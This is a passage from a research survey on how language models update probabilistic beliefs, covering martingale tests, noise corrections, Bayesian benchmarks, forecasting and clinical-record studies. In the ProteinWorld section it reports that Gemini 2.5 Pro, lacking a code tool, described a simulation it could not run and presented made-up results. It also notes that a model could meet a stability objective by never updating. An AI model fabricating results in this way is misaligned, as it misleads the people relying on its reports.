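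A single slope can also combine two opposite errors. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, studied 63,601 forecasts of company sales and found underreaction to ordinary news and overreaction to extreme news. They argue that an extreme jump in sales is usually temporary, but forecasters project it forward by the same simple rule as any other change. An extreme jump would then be weak evidence about next year, and Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found overreaction to weak evidence with cards. Because these sales forecasts were consensus forecasts, some of the underreaction may come from averaging.

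### Noise that looks like overreaction

All these tests rely on measurements of belief, which contain errors. A model may state different probabilities when asked the same question twice. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and judged how strongly the model believed something. When other models and two people did the same task, their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88.

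Suppose each reading equals the true belief plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between two consecutive readings contains two such errors, which add $2\sigma^2$ to expected movement at every step. The errors also lower measured uncertainty, but by the same amount at the start and the end, so they don't change the measured reduction in uncertainty. Excess movement therefore rises by $2\sigma^2$ per step.

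This effect can be large. If a model's belief stays at 0.60 but the readings have a standard deviation of 0.10, ten steps will add 0.20 of false movement, almost as much as the 0.25 expected of a belief that goes from even odds to certainty.

Noise also distorts the Martingale Score, because a reading that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one. For a rational reader, the measured slope is

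$$M_{\text{measured}} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\text{variance of true beliefs} + \sigma^2}$$

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points across cases and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 10, the slope is −0.2 instead of zero. Measurement error also lowers the Coibion–Gorodnichenko slope, because a forecast measured too high makes the revision look too large and the forecast error too low.

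Random noise thus cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and may have made them look smaller than they are. But systematic errors by the judge could create a positive slope, for instance if GPT-4o overestimates confidence more at the end of an argument than at its beginning.

Augenblick and Rabin knew about the extra $2\sigma^2$ and checked whether it could explain their forecasters' 20 percent excess movement. The errors would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 points for beliefs near 0.5, which they thought implausible. They also noted that such fluctuations could be real changes in belief. If a model's answers vary between requests on the same evidence, its users will experience the variation as repeated changes of belief.

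### Correcting for noise

Akke, Yang and colleagues developed a correction for the bias while studying how models choose chemistry and biology experiments (*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 had noticed the bias during a search for bugs, but its proposed fix did not remove all of it.

For the slope, Akke and colleagues use the reading from one step earlier. The usual calculation compares the change from $b_t$ to $b_{t+1}$ with $b_t$ itself, so the error in $b_t$ enters on both sides. The corrected slope is

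$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\text{Cov}(b_{t+1} - b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

The error in $b_{t-1}$ has nothing to do with the errors in the two later readings, so it drops out.

The correction for excess movement estimates how much movement noise adds and subtracts it. A reading that is too high makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small. Noise therefore pushes consecutive changes in opposite directions, and −2 times the average of their product estimates the movement noise adds per step. If this estimate is negative, Akke and colleagues subtract nothing.

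They tried both corrections on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent, with noise added to its beliefs:

| Measure | Correct value | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | 0 | −0.035 | +0.002 |
| Excess movement per step | 0 | +0.024 | −0.001 |

Without the correction, both measures would have found a rational agent guilty of overreaction. The language models in the study still overreacted after it.

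The method assumes that measurement errors are independent from one step to the next and average out to zero. Its correction for excess movement also treats a real overreaction that reverses immediately as noise. If the readings are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the middle one could be a measurement error or a real change in belief. Asking the model the same question several times before giving it more evidence measures the noise more directly, because its belief has had no reason to change.

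### A belief that never moves

A model that answers 0.50 after every piece of evidence passes all the tests based on the martingale property. Its answer never changes, so there are no changes to predict, and movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. The model still passes when the record includes the final outcome, because the last step from 0.50 to 0 or 1 has a movement of 0.25 and reduces uncertainty by 0.25.

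Augenblick and Rabin explain that a record of beliefs looks the same whether someone ignored evidence or never received it. They consider this an advantage in some settings, since a rational person can miss evidence. It is a serious weakness when the researcher knows the model had the evidence in its prompt.

Checking calibration, meaning whether events given a probability of 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time, does not solve the problem. A model that always answers with the correct base rate is perfectly calibrated. A reader of chips who forgets everything except the latest one, and says 0.70 after each red chip and 0.30 after each blue one, is also perfectly calibrated. But that reader fails the movement test badly, because the belief keeps swinging without becoming more certain.

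He et al. suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the martingale property as a standard of stable belief across a model's own successive answers. A model could meet either standard by never updating its beliefs, so training would also have to reward accuracy.

### Testing changes against the reporting order

Averaging can hide errors in opposite directions, as pooling all the months did with Guo and Wachter's stock returns. It can hide selection neglect in the same way.

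Suppose a model follows six races between candidates A and B. In three of them, officials first count ballots that favor A, and in the other three, ballots that favor B. The early count justifies no change of belief in any race, but the model neglects the order and moves 10 points toward whoever is ahead. It moves back when the other ballots come in:

| First ballots favor | Belief in A before the count | After the early ballots | After the later ballots | Last change |
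|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | +0.10 |

The last change averages zero over the six races. Its Martingale Score is −0.27, which looks like ordinary overreaction or noise. Akke and colleagues' correction brings the score to zero, because the belief before the count does not predict whether the last change will be up or down. A researcher who applied the correction would conclude that the model had no problem, but sorting the races by reporting order shows the error.

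The martingale property justifies this kind of sorting. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a rational reader's next change must be unrelated to anything known beforehand:

$$E[\,z \times (b_{t+1} - b_t)\,] = 0 \quad \text{for any } z \text{ known at time } t$$

The test for excess movement uses a $z$ that depends on the current belief, and other tests use the previous change as $z$. To test for selection neglect, $z$ can represent the reporting order, with a value of +1 if the ballots counted so far come from groups or places that usually favor A and −1 if they usually favor B. In the six races, the average of $z$ times the change is −0.10.

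A negative result means beliefs tend to move back away from the candidate the early ballots favored, as they would after selection neglect. A positive result means the model discounted the early count too much, as traders did with John Cornyn's lead in Texas. If a model makes the first error in some races and the second in others, the errors can again cancel out, so separating the results by state or type of ballot is also useful.

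The value of $z$ has to come from information available before the change. Past elections can show which way a state's early count usually leans, but using the same night's final results would create a pattern that nobody could have predicted at the time. The model must also have had information about the reporting order, or enough to infer it. Otherwise, a predictable drift may only reflect missing information. Running the same cases with and without a description of the order would help show whether the model lacked this information or failed to use it.

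## Language models on problems with a known correct answer

Tests based on the martingale property need many sequences of beliefs because nobody knows the correct belief at any point. When researchers generate the evidence themselves, they can calculate the Bayesian benchmark after each piece and measure how far a model is from it. On these problems, language models' performance ranges from random guessing to exact answers.

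### Coin flips

The coin problem that Samanta and colleagues set is a close relative of Edwards's chips. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and the model predicts the next flip as 100 flips come in. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after $t$ flips, $h$ of them heads, is

$$\frac{h+1}{t+2}$$

Three heads in four flips justify 0.67, and 75 heads in 100 justify 0.75.

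The researchers used coins that landed heads 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. They tested seven models further trained to follow instructions: Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction. Small models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly but often went too far toward 0 or 1.

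Both errors are hard to interpret because the prompt says only that the coin's bias is unknown, and the equal starting chances are the researchers' assumption. With a prior equivalent to having already seen 50 heads in 100 flips, the correct estimate after 75 heads in another 100 would be 0.625. The small models' apparent underreaction may therefore come partly from a strong prior that the coin is fair. Samanta and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), which attributed the error that remained after many flips to the prior.

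The models could be overshooting because they pick the likelier answer every time. The prompt asks for a prediction and allows only the letters A and B. If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, always predicting heads is right 75 percent of the time, while predicting heads on a random 75 percent of flips is right only 62.5 percent of the time. A model trained to give the best answer might therefore put nearly all its probability on the letter for heads even if its internal estimate is 0.75. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that letter probabilities are not a direct measure of belief. Asking the same models to state a percentage would help test this explanation.

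The larger models overshot both when the flips came in one prompt and when they came over many turns. The gap between the two formats was widest in the smallest Qwen model, and it may be due more to very short messages than to conversation. When each message contained two flips instead of one, that model's average error fell to its level with all 100 flips in one message.

### Guessing a viewer's taste

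A second task in the same study gives the model only indirect evidence. Samanta and colleagues used real film ratings to define four types of viewer, such as fans of dark thrillers and fans of family films. The model receives 50 ratings by one viewer, one at a time, with the film titles replaced by labels. As the ratings arrive, it has to identify the viewer's type and predict how many stars the viewer would give another film.

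The table shows how much of its probability each model put in the wrong place, on average, compared with the Bayesian benchmark. Zero is a perfect match and 100 is the worst possible:

| Model | Error on viewer type | Error on the new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 51 | 57 |
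| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |

Larger models were better at identifying the viewer but worse at predicting the rating, probably for the same reason that they overshot with coins. Suppose the correct chances of one to five stars are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 25 percent. A model that is certain of four stars misplaces 60 percent of its probability, though its average rating is only 0.3 stars too high. By a measure based on average ratings, most models did improve or stay the same as evidence came in.

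The comparison is also unfair to the models, as the researchers point out, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for each film, while the benchmark used the full spread of ratings. A reader who knows that thriller fans give a film 2.1 stars on average can't work out how often they give it four, so nobody could have matched the benchmark from the prompt alone.

### The right direction and the wrong size

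A model can respond to the right evidence and still update by the wrong amount. Imran and colleagues introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which only partly measures this error. It is the correlation between the changes in a model's log-odds and the changes its own likelihoods imply. They tested models with up to 15 billion parameters and no training beyond text prediction, and the coefficient rose steadily with size, for example from 0.67 to 0.74 between the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

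But a reader who always moved half as far as the evidence justified would get a perfect coefficient of 1. The low slopes described earlier show that these models underreacted, whereas Samanta and colleagues' larger models overreacted. The extra training in following instructions can make models overconfident, which could explain the difference, but neither study compared the same model before and after that training.

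How models update also depends on the strength of the evidence. Akke and colleagues, citing *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), report that models overreact to weak signals in card-drawing tasks, as Augenblick and colleagues found people do.

Updating can also get worse as a sequence goes on. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against an opponent of one of two types. Each type chose between two actions with its own fixed probabilities, so every move was like a chip drawn from one of two bags. The researchers asked the models which type they faced, and also trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the opponent's type from the numbers inside the network.

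The beliefs decoded from Llama 3.1 70B moved by about the right amount early in the game but too little later. The coherence coefficient for decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the game, and by the third turn in a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor. The models' stated beliefs were less coherent from the start and also became less coherent over time. The prompts were short, so their length is unlikely to have caused the decline.

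In log-odds, the tenth move should shift the belief as much as the first. However, the correct belief is often near certainty by then, and a probe that rarely gives extreme probabilities would show shrinking steps whatever the model had learned. Some of the apparent underreaction could therefore come from the scale, as with Edwards's students.

Better beliefs did not necessarily lead to better play. In about 95 percent of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to its decoded belief about the opponent's strategy.

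### Advice that contradicts the model

The effect of advice can also be calculated when the accuracy of its source is known. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The models were then told another model's answer and accuracy, and could revise their own answer. This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could vary its answer and accuracy.

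Suppose a model is 80 percent confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. The odds that the model's answer is correct fall from 4:1 to 12:7, or 63 percent, so the model should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 90 percent.

When the researchers hid its first answer, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, on average. In the example, a change that large would lower its confidence from 0.80 to 0.37 and reverse the answer. Its reaction to agreeing advice was 1.095 times the correct size. These ratios compare changes in probability, so they are not quite the same as response ratios in log-odds.

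Part of the contrast arises because confidence can't exceed 1. If an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time agrees, confidence should rise from 0.80 to 0.97, which leaves almost no room to overreact. A model also can't overreact when a perfect adviser disagrees, because it should then drop its answer completely. Ratios as high as 2.58 can only come from less accurate advisers, so this result may be another case of overreaction to weak signals.

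The model's changes of mind support that reading. With equal costs for both errors, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily:

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence below which switching is correct | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

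An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two answers provides no information. The model sometimes changed its answer when asked again without advice, so some of the switching would have happened anyway. But the threshold rose with the adviser's accuracy and stayed well above the correct threshold.

Showing Gemma its first answer had the opposite effect, raising its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although a model's own earlier reply is not new evidence. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed its answer. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 39 percent of the time if its first answer was visible and 85 percent if it was hidden. After allowing for the increase in confidence, Kumaran and colleagues still found that Gemma gave opposing advice twice the correct weight.

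The two errors partly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma's final confidence was 30 points too low when its answer was hidden and 9 points too high when its answer was visible. If a test always showed the answer, Gemma could appear to update fairly well. GPT-4o also made both errors.

The benchmark assumes that the two models' errors are independent, but according to the prompt, the adviser learned from exactly the same data. If the models share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than the benchmark assumes, and Gemma's nearly perfect response to that agreement would be a mild case of correlation neglect.

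### Strong evidence first

Bayes' rule can also provide a test when nobody knows the exact answer, because the order of the evidence shouldn't change the conclusion. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, applied this test to trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They split historical transcripts into pieces of evidence and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how strongly each supported or contradicted guilt. Six other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, acted as the court and decided whether to convict after each of three rounds. These models saw the evidence without the ratings, either with the most incriminating items first or in the reverse order.

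Models convicted more often when the most incriminating evidence came first. Conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even with instructions to use Bayes' rule.

Weak evidence of guilt should still raise the probability of guilt. If the odds start even, a strong item with a likelihood ratio of 9 justifies a probability of 0.90, and adding a weak item with a ratio of 1.5 raises it to 0.93. A reader who instead averages the probabilities each item would justify alone, 0.90 and 0.60, will drop to 0.75 on hearing the weak one. Cheng and colleagues propose a different explanation, a bias toward first impressions, in which models discount later evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. Such a bias could explain why the order affects the verdict, but it does not explain why conviction rates fall, because discounting the later evidence should keep them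 high.

A fall can also be correct, because some of the later items contradict guilt. The fair comparison is therefore between verdicts after the last round. When instructed to follow Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted after the first round in 87 percent of cases with the incriminating evidence first and 22 percent with it last. That gap is not evidence of an order effect, because the two groups of verdicts rested on different evidence. Verdicts are also a coarse measure, because a small difference in belief can turn an acquittal into a conviction.

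### Invented proteins

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) has the best results. In its main test, ProteinWorld, a model has to identify a protein from laboratory measurements. The proteins, their properties and the experiments are all invented, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. Each world has eight proteins and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the exact probability distributions and every result so far. The model both updates its beliefs and picks the next experiment.

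For example, in a smaller world with four proteins, an experiment measures one property and returns −1.47. That property has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43 for a protein called Xylocorein, and a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81 for Nebulase. Under normal distributions with these values, the result is 29 times as likely with Xylocorein as with Nebulase. The other two proteins are practically ruled out, so the correct probabilities are 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase.

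Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, answered 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to reply immediately. It excluded the other two proteins and ranked the remaining two in the right order, but it put the odds between them at less than 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1, a response ratio of about 0.17. With its reasoning mode on, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before answering, it calculated each likelihood in turn and got both probabilities exactly right.

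Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast in 40 full runs. Without reasoning, all five models they tested (Qwen 2.5, Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 and two versions of Gemma 4) diverged widely from the benchmark after only a few experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability, while the older ones did no better than guessing. With reasoning, Qwen 3.6 and both Gemma models came close to the exact answer regardless of how many experiments they had seen. The larger Gemma model also identified proteins as well as an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off for length because the models kept rechecking correct results for thousands of tokens.

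### When the calculation is too hard to do by hand

A harder version of ProteinWorld links the properties to one another and adds noise to the measurements, so no simple formula gives the likelihoods. The practical solution is simulation: generate many random examples of each protein and see how often they produce the observed results. The next table compares the benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments in a small world of this kind:

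| Protein | Benchmark | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini determined that it needed a simulation, described one it could not run, and reported made-up results. When instructed not to simulate, it used rough approximations and excluded two proteins that together had a 42 percent chance of being correct. An error like this is hard to undo because, under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and its answers almost matched the benchmark. Over the full set of runs, it performed as well as the ideal agent. Gemma 4, when it lacked tools,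 determined that it could not run code and went straight to approximation without inventing results.

### Twenty questions

In Filbry and colleagues' other test, the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. No outside source specifies how likely a "yes" is for each animal, so the researchers ask the model how probable each answer would be for each candidate. They multiply these likelihoods and compare the product with the probability the model gives after seeing all the answers together. A model with false ideas about the animals could still get a perfect score if it combined them correctly.

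Without reasoning, models failed this test of consistency as well, and the weakest model ended up assigning almost no probability to the right animal. Reasoning improved all three models that supported it, and the larger Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The list of candidate animals changes during the game, which ordinary Bayesian updating does not allow for, so the procedure could cause some of the inconsistency.

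Consistency also depends on whether a model can see its other answers. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100 percent. In separate conversations, the models broke rules like this one in more than half of the scenarios in almost every comparison. In a single conversation, Gemini broke them in 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30. Researchers who ask for each belief in a new conversation may therefore record inconsistencies unrelated to the evidence.

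### Reasoning, tools and stated likelihoods

Reasoning has the clearest effect, because Filbry and colleagues turned it on and off in the same models on the same problems. Its absence also helps explain the poor results in other studies. Samanta and colleagues read their models' beliefs from the probabilities of single letters, and Kumaran and colleagues did much the same, so those models could not reason before answering. Their errors show how models respond immediately, which could be very different from what a current model concludes after a page of calculation.

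Newer models do better even without reasoning, but in ProteinWorld they were better only at picking the right protein. Code matters most when the likelihoods are too complicated to calculate by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so more recent models with code should do at least as well on problems of this kind.

ProteinWorld also supplies everything that Bayes' rule requires. The film task gives averages without the spread, and the trials give no likelihoods, so a model has to judge for itself how much weight to give a witness's story. Sobotka and colleagues offer some evidence that supplying the likelihoods matters. When the prompt stated how each type of opponent played, the beliefs of the larger models they tested matched the opponent's type more than 75 percent of the time. When the models had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs, accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance.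 But accuracy also fell below 65 percent when the prompt stated a separate strategy for each of two kinds of round, so extra steps can lower accuracy even when the likelihoods are available.

None of these studies varied only whether the likelihoods were stated. Researchers could easily test this by giving a reasoning model the same protein measurements with and without the variances. The result would matter for ordinary use, since people who paste in early county results rarely say how likely those results were under each outcome.

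### Why these tests miss selection neglect

Independent draws under a stated rule do not test selection neglect. The coin flips arrive in the order they happened, and each is as representative as the next, so a model that does not account for how evidence reaches it is still correct to treat the flips so far as typical.

In ProteinWorld and twenty questions, the model can ignore how the evidence was selected, even though it chooses what to find out next. Its choice depends only on results it has already seen, so Rubin's condition holds. The trials do present evidence in an order that depends on its content, but the order effect concerns verdicts on the complete evidence, when selection no longer matters. To test for selection neglect, researchers would have to tell the models that the most incriminating evidence comes first and check their beliefs after the first round.

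A model could therefore get a perfect score on every one of these tasks and still fail when someone draws three chips and shows the red ones first. A model that can solve ProteinWorld should be able to calculate the correct belief in that case if the prompt states the rule. But none of these tasks requires the separate ability to notice that such a rule might apply when nobody mentions it.

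## Language models on forecasts, experiments and patient records

Realistic tasks don't supply the likelihoods. A model has to work out how much a headline, a batch of laboratory results or a patient's latest readings should change its estimate, and the researchers who grade it face the same difficulty. Their findings conflict, with models updating too little after news in some studies, shifting further toward their prior beliefs in others, and overreacting to every new batch of data in still others.

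### Headlines and the Metaculus crowd

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) compared models' revisions with those of people on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probabilities for public events into a community forecast. Their test, EvolveCast, uses 203 yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts each. They treated a new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for news from the week before, and kept the article most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

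Six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, answered each question twice. Three of them had extra training in reasoning. The first prompt used the date the question opened, and the second used the date of the news and included the article's title and headline.

The researchers sorted every revision into up, down or no real change. The best model matched the crowd 35 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers asked only for the direction, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 49 percent. It could apparently infer the direction from many headlines for which it failed to give a suitable probability. The two larger reasoning models tended to answer "no change," while the smallest often answered "up" when the crowd's estimate had fallen or stayed the same. Giving the larger two all the news since the question opened, instead of only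 the latest item, lowered their agreement with the crowd by about three percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models update too conservatively. The small models clearly did badly, but the size of their error is uncertain. The models stated probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a change of four percentage points. The researchers also rescaled the crowd's forecasts with a formula that turns a rise from 80 to 90 percent into one of less than four points, and a rise from 10 to 20 percent into one of about twelve. Finally, the crowd's change covers the whole period since the question opened, while the model in the main test saw only one headline and should usually move less than people who have read them all.

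### Reasoning without new evidence

He and colleagues studied how a model's beliefs change as it keeps thinking. They had GPT-4o and five other models from 2024 and 2025 reason about three kinds of question: forecasts, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. For each combination of model, topic and instructions, they calculated the Martingale Score, which is positive when high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further.

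With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.037, a belief of 0.80 rises by nearly two percentage points more per reasoning step than a belief of 0.30, and the difference can add up over a long argument. Instructions to think critically made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with them, 0.075 without instructions and 0.082 when the model had to defend its first view, with overlapping margins of error.

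The researchers also had models debate copies of themselves. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 debate scores differed reliably from zero, and 12 were slightly negative. These estimates are less precise, but they suggest that entrenchment depends on how a model reasons. Setups with scores further from zero produced less accurate answers on forecasting questions.

### Choosing laboratory experiments

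Akke and colleagues found the opposite error. They had five frontier models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best chemical reaction, protein or material. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments, and the researchers looked up the results in one of seven sets of real measurements. They then used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from the model's reasoning, the probability it assigned to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best combination.

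Akke and colleagues found that all the models overreacted on every data set analyzed for beliefs, even after correction for measurement noise. The models' beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. Early results can be very informative and so justify a large first move, but the beliefs moved more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The researchers infer that the first batch overwrote most of what the models had believed before, although it contained only three to ten results from hundreds or thousands of possible experiments.

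The models' choices matched these beliefs fairly well (correlation 0.76). The models also stayed close to experiments already listed in the prompt, even though they mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their reasoning records. When the researchers removed the list and left the models a statistical tool with access to the same data, the models explored more, but their results did not reliably improve.

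A model can overreact on average and still keep underrating an option it never tries, because it gets no results that could correct the mistake. In one data set, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst.

### Intensive-care records

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within the next day. It made one estimate from the current records alone and another from those records plus its own previous assessment.

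For Qwen3-8B, the main model, the previous assessment increased the error in 46 percent of cases, reduced it in 30 percent and made no difference in the rest. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. The results were nearly the same for a second group of patients, who were at risk of needing drugs to raise their blood pressure. In seven other open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the previous assessment also increased the error more often than it reduced it, though by smaller margins.

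Much of this harm may come from a general rise in the estimates. The previous assessment raised them by 9.5 points on average, but at most half concerned patients who went on a ventilator within a day, so raising every estimate would hurt more often than it helped. If the true share was 31 percent, a uniform rise of 9.5 points would account for the entire increase in error. Qwen3-8B also had little predictive skill to lose. Given one patient who would need a ventilator within a day and one who would not, it ranked the first as riskier only about 54 percent of the time, with or without its history.

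To see what moved the estimates, Zeng and Zhang kept the previous assessment fixed and invented new breathing measurements that were better or worse than the last ones by matching amounts. The table shows the average change in estimated risk, in percentage points:

| Size of the change in readings | Worse readings | Better readings |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
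| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

Low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but this explains only part of the gap. Relative to the room available, moderate and strong bad news still moved the model more than good news did. Some of this difference may be correct, because equal steps in the readings are not equally strong evidence. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 96 percent can drop seven points to an alarming 89, but can rise only four. The study has no benchmark for how large the difference should be.

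In another test, the researchers kept the patient's records the same and changed only the previous risk estimate. Raising it from 10 to 90 percent raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 points. The records already summarized the patient's whole stay, so an earlier estimate should have added almost nothing, and this one was invented and given without reasons. By contrast, when the researchers presented the old measurements again as an update, the model's estimate stayed the same 97 percent of the time.

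These controlled tests used only Qwen3-8B, which had the worst balance of harm to help of the eight models. It also answered without writing out any reasoning, and reasoning greatly improved updating in Filbry and colleagues' protein problems.

### A filter for the model's own history

Zeng and Zhang first tried to fix the problem with instructions. Telling the model to assess the current evidence before looking at its old estimate reduced the pull of that estimate by 1.4 points but did not make the answers more accurate. Warning it that the old estimate might be wrong reduced the pull by a similar amount and slightly increased the average error.

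The other remedy, evidence-validated longitudinal updating (EVLU), works outside the model. It compares the model's estimates with and without the previous assessment, and keeps the estimate that uses it only if the difference agrees with the trend in the patient's measurements. Each of seven measurements, including oxygen saturation and blood acidity, counts as a vote that the patient is better, worse or unchanged. Suppose the model estimates the patient's risk at 40 percent from the current records alone and 55 percent when it also sees its previous assessment. If the rule requires a lead of two votes, EVLU returns 55 percent only when "worse" votes outnumber "better" votes by at least two. Otherwise it returns 40 percent.

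Among revisions that changed accuracy, the share that made it worse fell from 60 to 47 percent when the rule required a lead of two votes. Keeping the same number of revisions at random left the share at 60 percent, so voting did select better revisions. But the rule kept the history-based estimate in only 5.6 percent of cases, and in 1.7 percent when it required a lead of three. Even then, the average error was no lower than that of estimates made without any history, so never showing the model its old estimate would have worked about as well on these records.

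### What news does to a forecast

Forecasting systems usually let a model search for news before it answers, and this helps recent models. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight models 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, and gave them search tools designed to hide anything published later. Search raised all eight models' scores, by an average of 3.4 points on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Models that read more pages tended to gain more. On 54 questions with a price on the prediction market Polymarket, the best three models scored slightly above the market.

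Most other studies report the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. *Hindcast* (2026) found that searching an archive improved this score for eight of nine models, mostly on questions the archive covered well. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked an agent's beliefs during its research. On one set of questions, the agent's score improved from 0.200 to 0.160, but it improved unevenly and nearly stopped improving in the last quarter of the work.

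Small models can forecast less accurately after reading news. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 news about 500 questions, 15 percent of which resolved "yes." The model's average forecast rose from 33 to 49 percent, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Forecasting 15 percent for every question would have scored 0.127.

The forecasts also rose with the number of relevant articles, from 20 percent with none to 46 percent with three to five. This may be because likelier events get more coverage, so the researchers' other test is more convincing. They added five articles written to be balanced, which should have left the average forecast about the same, but it rose by nearly four points. The model seems to have treated coverage itself as a reason to expect the event. Forecasting from each article separately and taking the median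 improved the score from 0.250 to 0.222.

The effect of news also varies by subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave GPT-5 and three other models up to ten news snippets per question. All four became more accurate on finance, while three of the four became less accurate on entertainment and on technology. Each subject had only 25 questions, so one answer changes a score by four points. In one case, a model correctly doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June, then read speculation about an increase and changed its answer. In another, a model confused the academic program in the question with a trucking show that had the same acronym, a mistake unrelated to how far a belief should move.

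Studies that search the web after the event can also retrieve pages that reveal the outcome. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, avoided this by saving what four search services returned every two days for 150 open prediction-market questions, then replaying the results to models once the outcomes were known. When they reran some of the searches afterward with a filter for older pages, the results all but revealed the outcome for up to 92 percent of the questions. Karkar and Chopra relied on such a filter and removed the late articles they noticed, so their results may overstate how much news helps. With the saved results, Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 0.300 without news to 0.218, and GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 0.260 to 0.217. The gains of two other models were too uncertain to count on.

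### Model-generated economic expectations

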